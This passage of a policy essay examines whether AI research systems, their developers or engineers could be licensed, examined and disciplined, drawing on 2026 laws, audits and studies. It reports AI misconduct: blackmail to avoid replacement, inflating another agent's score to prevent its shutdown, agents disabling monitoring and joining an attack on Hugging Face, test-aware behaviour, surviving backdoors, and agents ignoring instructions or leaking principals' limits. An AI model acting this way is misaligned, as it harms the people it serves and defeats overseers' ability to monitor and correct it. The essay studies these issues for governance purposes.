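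This is an easier case than medicine. A business can see whether it recovered its money, even if it can't tell whether a better lawyer would have recovered more, and a mistake costs at most a modest debt and some fees. The solicitors also already had licenses they could lose, so the regulator did not need a new way to penalize errors made by software.

### Bills that would recognize AI as a practitioner

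The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, introduced in the US House of Representatives, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs under federal law. The AI would need authorization under a state statute and approval or clearance from the FDA. It is unclear whether a temporary agreement like Utah's would meet the state requirement. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*.

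The *Clinical AI Services Act* comes closer to a true license. This model law, drafted for state legislators by the conservative group ALEC, would create a new class of health provider for autonomous AI, with its own state license. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a version from the Cicero Institute think tank, includes a declaration that regulators must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents. That is a reasonable precaution, given how boards have treated outsiders. But companies could also use it to attack a board that objects for good medical reasons, since doctors who warn about an unsafe AI will often be its competitors.

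## Could an AI system that does research be examined, trained and bound by a code?

Most human researchers need no license. A chemist may invent a drug and publish the formula without anyone's permission, though she would need a license to prescribe it. The law mainly controls risky projects, and trust in the results depends on other researchers being able to check them. An AI research system could take exams, work under supervision and follow a written code, but all three work best where people can already judge the result.

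### How human research is governed

An American university scientist who wants to test a drug on people must usually get approval from an institutional review board. This committee has at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. Congress called for such boards in 1974, two years after a news report revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. The board approves projects rather than people, so a scientist needs new approval for each trial. Other committees review experiments on animals and many experiments that alter genes. Britain is a partial exception, since anyone who experiments on live animals there needs a personal license as well as an approved project.

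Researchers don't have to pass an exam before they publish, because their readers are mostly experts who can judge the work for themselves. In principle, that makes research the opposite of a credence good, but the checks are slow and often weak. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees of reviewers. The results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

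Replication is a better test. In 2015 a group of 270 researchers published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. A statistically significant effect appeared in 97% of the originals and 36% of the repeats. The American government can also bar scientists from federal grants for inventing data, falsifying results or plagiarizing, but only after someone notices the misconduct. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for years before three younger colleagues reported him in 2011.

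Peer review and replication depend on publication. AI developers keep much of their research secret, so outsiders cannot review or replicate it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, warns that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release, and that these releases are patchy.

### What AI systems do in research now

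In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above the next level down, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work, so the figures are the company's estimate of its own progress.

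METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI, which mainly worked as an assistant to human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check these findings.

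METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on harder work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

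The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One reviewer said the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals that didn't work and concluding that no such signal could work.

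Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but developers have since released stronger models. The two sets of findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up work whose goal a human has defined and still be bad at deciding which questions to ask or when the evidence is good enough.

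### What could an exam show?

An AI is easier to examine than a person in some ways. One exam covers every copy of the same model, whereas each new surgeon has to be tested separately. Examiners can run the exam thousands of times and change the wording to see whether the answers change, and the model will not remember earlier attempts unless its developer trains it on them. They can also read a log of everything it did. But every copy has the same blind spots, so a thousand copies might all make the same mistake on the same day, which is unlikely with a thousand surgeons.

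Writing an exam that stays difficult for AI systems is hard. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests meant to challenge AI for years now become saturated within months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for their results to distinguish them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

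Peer review might work as an exam for an AI scientist, since nobody can saturate it, but examiners would need to know how many papers the developer had submitted. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the acceptances.

Models also change faster than outsiders can examine them. On November 5, METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's July models. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, neither of which was public. Developers use their models for research before releasing them, so an exam required only before public release would come too late.

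An AI research system could get a perfect score on a long exam and still fail often in use. Suppose it completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999 to the power of 3,000). So at the usual 95% confidence level, the exam can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. At a rate of about 1 in 1,000, a system that does 100,000 tasks a day could still have about 100 serious failures a day.

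| Test tasks, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Possible failures a day at 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

As a general rule, if a system passes every test, the lowest failure rate that examiners can rule out is three divided by the number of tests. Examiners could run 300,000 tests if a computer could mark them, as it can for many programming tasks, but not if an expert needed several days to grade each one, as with the papers in the NeurIPS experiment. The rule also assumes that the examiners notice every failure. If they notice only half, the lowest rate they can rule out doubles.

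### Systems that recognize a test

The calculation depends on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes that doubtful. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. If shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

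There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes what a model does. In about 13% of one set of transcripts from Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, bad behavior became more common in some tests.

Suppose the system in the example recognizes 90% of its 3,000 test tasks and always behaves well on those. Only the other 300 tasks are informative, so the exam can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100, or 1,000 failures a day. If the system recognizes every test task, even a perfect score shows only that it can behave well.

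Human candidates also know when they are taking an exam, which is one reason exams are poor at detecting dishonesty. An examiner could try to hide the test, but Kirgis and colleagues told their agents they were being evaluated, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. It may be better to check a random sample of the system's real work afterward. The system would then have no test to recognize, although it might still guess that someone could be watching. However, reviewers would have to judge this work without an answer key.

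### What would a residency require?

A medical residency works because the supervising surgeon can do the operation and step in if the new doctor makes a mistake. Proposals for licensing clinical AI use the same idea. A residency for an AI research system could start with questions its supervisors have answered in unpublished work, as in the NeurIPS experiment. The supervisors would know the subject well, and the system could not look up their findings.

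That would be slow, because each project needs an unpublished study and an expert with days to spare. There are already too few supervisors for ordinary work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks each of their actions, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a human.

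This kind of monitoring can stop an agent from doing something forbidden, such as deleting a colleague's files. It is much less likely to detect a badly designed experiment, because every step may be permitted.

AI reviewers could take over some of the supervision. In the NeurIPS experiment, reviews by another copy of the model found many of the faults that the human experts found later, and they never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a reviewer would recognize a good one. The agents also misused the criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both cited the most lenient outside review in their final reports.

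Supervisors also need to know how many errors they miss, and one way to estimate this is to plant some. Suppose an examiner secretly adds 20 errors to a batch of AI research, and the supervisors find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If they find real errors at the same 60% rate, the batch had about 50 real errors, and about 20 of those remain undetected. This estimate gives a measured reason to expand or restrict the system's independence. The method works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and it can't test for kinds of error that no human understands, because nobody can plant them.

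The supervisors' impressions would be a poor substitute. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while METR thought that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a company can speed up its programmers and still have to wait for its experiments. But METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had found that people answer such questions badly. Supervisors' ratings of new doctors also did not predict which doctors' patients would die.

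Even when nobody can judge a result, a residency could require the system to make it easier to check. For example, the system might have to state in advance what evidence would prove it wrong, and a separate team could repeat its key experiments. Making results reproducible is not enough, since the agents in the NeurIPS experiment supplied a script that reproduced every result in their papers, but the experiments were badly designed.

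### Written codes for models

Developers already write something like codes of conduct for their models. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position. OpenAI has published several versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Like professional codes, both documents set priorities for when instructions conflict.

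| | American engineers' code | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | A society of engineers | The developer | The developer |
| What comes first | Public safety | Not undermining human oversight of AI | OpenAI's own rules, then those of its business customers, then users |
| What to do about a dangerous order | Refuse, and warn an authority if overruled | Refuse and object openly, but do not report it to outsiders without permission | Refuse if it breaks the rules, but do not act independently to benefit humanity |
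| How it takes effect | Mainly punishment after a breach | Mainly training | Mainly training |

The biggest difference is that the engineers' code can require them to warn outsiders about a danger to the public. Anthropic's constitution accepts that reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders could be right in principle, but tells Claude to basically rule it out for now because Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet. This precaution is reasonable because an AI that misunderstood a project could repeat the same false accusation in thousands of conversations. But a research system that found its developer hiding a danger could obey its code without the public ever finding out.

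A developer can train a model directly on a code of conduct, which no profession can do with its members. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about a short set of principles against secretly breaking rules or hiding information. In tests unlike the training, the rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. No ethics course for auditors has had a comparable measured effect. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this reasoning reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in real work.

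Other tests have found that models often break their developers' codes. In 2025 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used AI models to judge compliance, and these judges can also be wrong.

The NeurIPS experiment tested whether agents follow rules during a long research project. The agents ignored instructions on how long to explore and how often to get outside reviews, and both papers exceeded the page limit. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make a result look better. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. This is encouraging, although the agents had little to gain from lying and knew that experts would examine their work.

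### Who would owe a duty of loyalty?

A developer that writes its own code of conduct can change it whenever it likes. A fiduciary duty would limit that freedom. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that this duty should fall on the developer, not the AI. The developer decides how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect these decisions, but come to depend on them as they share more information over months of use.

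Lange argues that an AI developer owes users a fiduciary duty because designing an assistant that appears attentive and concerned for their interests is in effect a promise to act for them. Power over users wouldn't be enough to create this duty, since employers have power over their employees without owing them one. Under Lange's argument, the developer owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candor. It could breach these duties without harming anyone, for example by training an assistant to keep people talking when that conflicts with their interests. It would have to remove the conflict, neutralize it or stop.

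Erickson (2026) makes a similar case in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* and notes that conversational AI currently owes users no fiduciary duty. If a platform took money from payday lenders, for example, a loyal assistant would have to disclose this before giving advice on a business loan. Erickson would place the legal duty on the company that designs and deploys the assistant, to answer the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty.

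A stronger objection is that the company has other loyalties. In 2019 the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users. Law firms and medical groups face a milder version of this conflict, but they usually don't depend on keeping clients' attention.

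Some duties of loyalty are easy to test in an AI, because a log records everything it says. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 models negotiate for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and sales. If the owner of a bicycle would accept as little as $300, for example, a loyal agent must not sell it for less or reveal that figure to the buyer. It must also ask the owner before accepting an offer that needs her approval. Software checked each negotiation against rules like these.

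The models broke at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. They revealed the person's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The task was feasible, since a simple program written with knowledge of the test got the right outcome without a breach 92% of the time. When Liu added one sentence in which that program revealed the limit, it still made its deals but lost everything it had previously gained above the limit, a loss that counting only completed deals would have missed.

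Liu tested only models that anyone can download, and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the leading commercial models may do better. The simulated opponent also exploited every leak, which real opponents often fail to do. The test still shows that a model can finish a task and breach its duty to the person it works for, and that examiners can detect this with little effort when the duty is specific. They could write similar checks for research, such as whether a system disclosed every failed experiment, but a check for whether it chose a fair comparison would be much harder to write.

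### Who is the client of AI research?

When a hospital uses an AI system to analyse a drug trial, the hospital is the client, and its patients depend on the answer. But when a developer uses its own system to build the next one, the developer is also the user, so a duty of loyalty from developer to user protects nobody else. Lange's argument covers only the relationship between a developer and individual users, with society as a separate party.

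Later users of the new model depend on this research, as do people who never use it but could be harmed if it is dangerous. None of them chooses what the system works on, and the developer decides how much computing power goes to safety research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety work. The company cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

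The developer also decides what the public learns. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the company's cuts to METR's report. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that what drove the speedup was commercially sensitive and that revealing it could help other companies go faster. The cuts may serve the public's interest as well as Anthropic's, but outsiders can't judge without seeing what the company removed.

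The two interests can diverge over warnings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An AI research system that helped to assess such a threshold would be in much the same position as an auditor, except that its duty to the public currently comes from a document that its developer wrote and can rewrite, whereas a company cannot cancel its auditor's legal duty to investors.

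## Who would hold the license of an AI research system, and who could take it away?

An AI system's developer is the best candidate to hold its license because the developer can repair or withdraw the system and has revenue to lose. So far, American states have passed laws on auditing developers but not on licensing them. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, and California has begun to regulate the auditors.

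### Disciplining a model

A developer could bar an AI research system from some experiments, retrain it or withdraw it, much as a licensing board can limit a surgeon's practice, require retraining or revoke the license. Each measure could apply to every copy the developer runs, whereas removing one careless surgeon doesn't stop other careless surgeons from practicing.

These measures can protect people from a bad system, but they probably won't deter it, because it has no income or career to lose.

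If a model did act to stay in service, threatening to remove it might make its behavior worse. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company, where they could learn that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so the experiment shows only that a threat of replacement can provoke harmful behavior.

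Retraining does not always remove a fault. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave whenever a particular signal appeared in their instructions. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behavior. One method made the models better at recognizing the signal, so they behaved well in tests that lacked it. A board that ordered a developer to retrain a model would still need evidence that the fault was gone.

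A penalty therefore has to fall on the developer, which decides how carefully to test a model and when to release it.

### The cost of withdrawing a model

Suppose businesses use a model for a million tasks a day, and each task is worth $1 more than it would be with the next best model. One task in 100,000 goes badly wrong and costs somebody $50,000. The model does $1 million of good and $500,000 of harm a day, so withdrawing it would leave people worse off overall. But if 2% of the tasks cause 90% of the harm, blocking only those tasks would prevent $450,000 of harm a day and lose $20,000 of benefit.

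In most cases, a sensible regulator would restrict a widely used model rather than withdraw it. Developers know this, which weakens the threat of withdrawal. Audit regulators have had the same difficulty since Arthur Andersen collapsed and left only four very large firms.

Users can also resist a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many users complained.

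Regulators sometimes withdraw every copy of a product. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash, costing Boeing around $20 billion. Airlines had to cancel many flights, but they had other aircraft. A company that had built all its research around one AI system might have no substitute ready. And nobody can withdraw a model whose files anyone may download, because the developer does not control the copies.

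### Can AI systems police one another?

AI systems could review one another much more cheaply than doctors can, but several reviewers are better than one only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose five reviewers each miss half of the flaws in a research project. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a given flaw about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If they are copies of one model and all miss the same flaws, the five together still miss half.

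Most groups of AI reviewers would probably fall between these extremes. If all five reviewers can't detect the same 30% of flaws, and each misses another 20% at random, together they miss about 30%. A thousand more copies would hardly change that, but one human who caught half of the flaws the AI reviewers can't detect would reduce it to about 15%.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one popular set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

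An AI reviewer also has to report what it finds. It wouldn't lose referrals or have to face colleagues it had reported, so it lacks some of doctors' reasons for staying silent. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper from a conference on multi-agent systems, argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle. It treats whistleblowing as breaking a rule, the duty of secrecy, for the public good. A system designed so that it could never break a rule couldn't blow the whistle in this sense.

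The paper makes a moral case and does not measure how often agents report misconduct. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this for misconduct by people. They gave models staged evidence of wrongdoing during another task, and some models reported it to outsiders without being asked. Models reported less often when the task was more complex, which is a bad sign for long research projects, and much more often when they were instructed to act morally.

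There is less evidence on whether AI systems report each other. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models inflated another agent's score when a bad score would have led to that agent's shutdown. These tests were also staged, but METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had cooperated in a real attack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

Monitoring by AI can also fail if the agents can interfere with it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Peer review among AI systems is still worth having because it can examine far more work than people can. But it needs human checks on a sample and a reporting channel that the agents under review can't alter.

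### Three possible license holders

| License holder | What it could lose | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Permission to do certain tasks | One decision can cover every copy | The threat does not deter it, and each new version may need a new license |
| A responsible human | Her career | She can refuse to approve the work | She may not understand it, and her employer controls the system |
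| The developer | Revenue, and permission to train or sell models | It controls the training and can pay for harm | It may be too important to shut down |

A license for the model would mainly help define its scope of practice. Holding a human responsible works only when she can follow the research.

Aviation combines all three approaches. Regulators approve each aircraft design, but the manufacturer holds that approval and must correct faults that appear later. Pilots and mechanics hold their own licenses. An AI developer could similarly hold a separate license for each major version of a research system. The license could limit how that version is used, and the developer could name people who must approve the riskiest work. If a version proved dangerous, the regulator could suspend its license without closing the company.

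### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the people who build AI. Sharma, a law professor, argues that companies cut corners under market pressure, and that consumers and regulators can't see inside their products. Engineers can, and they make the decisions that lead to harm. Under the proposal, engineers would need a license to build commercial AI products. They would also develop technical standards for each field and police themselves, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Licensing AI Engineers*. A witness mentioned the proposal at a Senate hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

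Today, an engineer who objects to an unsafe release can resign, but the company can replace her. The proposal is attractive because it would be harder for the company to go ahead with the release if every replacement also needed a license and could lose it for approving the release.

But self-policing has one of the weakest records of any part of professional regulation, and Sharma acknowledges the risk that a profession will protect itself. Restricting entry would also raise the pay of people who are already scarce.

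A more basic objection is that examiners would not know what to test. As Schneier notes, people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, opposed it in 1999 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers could work without it. A compulsory exam would attract more candidates, but examiners would still have no settled account of how to build a safe model. Midwifery licenses could save lives because officials already knew that handwashing prevented deaths.

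AI is also taking over more of the engineers' work. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, a rule that requires licenses only for humans will cover less of the work each year. A narrower rule might still help. As under the rule of responsible charge in professional engineering, a few senior people would have to approve each large training run and could lose their licenses for approving one they had not examined.

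### What developers must do now

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law goes further than earlier ones in California and New York because it makes developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). This requirement covers companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and that penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

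Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. An embarrassing audit might worry the company more. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the Act is modeled largely on the California and New York laws. California's law lets each large developer write its own safety framework. If Illinois auditors hold a company mainly to its own framework, it could pass by following a weak one.

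| Measure | Legal force | What it does | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding on developers | Requires disclosure, incident reports and a yearly outside audit | In force January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors | Requires them to register and be independent | Registry due by December 1, 2027; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
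| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Gives expert auditors a state designation | Criteria due by May 1, 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Commits six companies to internal and outside checks | Signed September 29, 2026 |

The three states' laws act as a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because they are similar and the main developers operate in all three. Doctors, by contrast, generally need a new license when they move to another state.

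California signed its two laws on September 9, 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes AB 1405's requirements for anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would compromise their judgment, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past year, was responsible at the client for what is being audited. They must keep records for ten years. The state can remove them from the registry, but they don't have to pass an exam to join it.

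SB 813 adds something like certification. Auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risk can become "independent verification organizations". Neither California law requires a developer to hire one, but developers have an incentive to do so because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm from a model, although the audit doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Dropping that presumption was probably wise, because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

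Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company can choose its own examiner, as audit firms did before 2002.

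Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator on site could see problems that a yearly visit would miss. But without a law behind these pledges, the companies can still decide what evaluators see and publish, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report.

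### California's next step

In November 2026, California officials and four outside experts recommended that the state strengthen its AI rules by setting baseline standards and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

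The state would license the auditors and could revoke those licenses. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also suggest officials might assign auditors to developers. That would address a conflict of interest that auditors themselves describe. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they keep getting work.

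The proposals would let officials order an immediate shutdown, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. The shutdown power is similar to a medical board's power to suspend a dangerous doctor before a full hearing.

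None of this is law yet. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on shutdown powers and incident reporting.

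Meanwhile, California is using older laws. On November 16 its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published reports and strengthened its safeguards.

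The complaint also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), it says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, too little to deter companies in this industry. A court might count violations differently. Losing profits or having to change how it trains models would hurt OpenAI far more than that penalty. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

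### A promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that commitment with a policy under which it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, though it promised regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. That could well be true, but a company that didn't want to lose customers would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

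Either way, the promise lasted less than three years. Anthropic could drop it without anyone's permission, and no comparable rule bound its competitors. A profession's rules are more durable because they bind competitors too. A surgeon who refuses to perform unnecessary operations loses less business if her rivals could lose their licenses for performing them.

If competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should want rules that bind everyone, and to some extent it does. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that in September Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, and that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed him. An agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law, which is another reason for a government to set the limit.

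### Would the rules protect the largest developers?

Newsom says that AI chief executives are "begging for regulation". George Stigler's work on how industries acquire regulation gives reason to be wary of such requests. Plumbers and accountants also asked for regulation, and it kept newcomers out.

Compliance costs could have this effect in AI. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.01% from one with $50 billion. Large developers also have the best chance of shaping the standards. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish them, and smaller rivals are not among the signatories.

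The Illinois law addresses part of this objection by exempting companies below $500 million from the audit. Training a leading model already costs so much that an audit fee would add little to the barrier. The industry's support is also not unanimous. Technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of SB 813, while AI safety groups supported it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

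The November proposals are less clear on this point. The governor's office says the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, while UA.News describes them as rules for major developers. If the broader reading is right, a university laboratory might have to meet requirements designed for OpenAI. The experts also propose funding CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. That could help smaller researchers, though probably not enough for them to compete with the largest companies.

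Accountants and doctors who were already in practice were often exempt from the exams they wanted for newcomers. A licensing law for AI would deserve suspicion if it likewise exempted existing models from tests that new ones had to pass, or if it let the largest developers choose the examiners.
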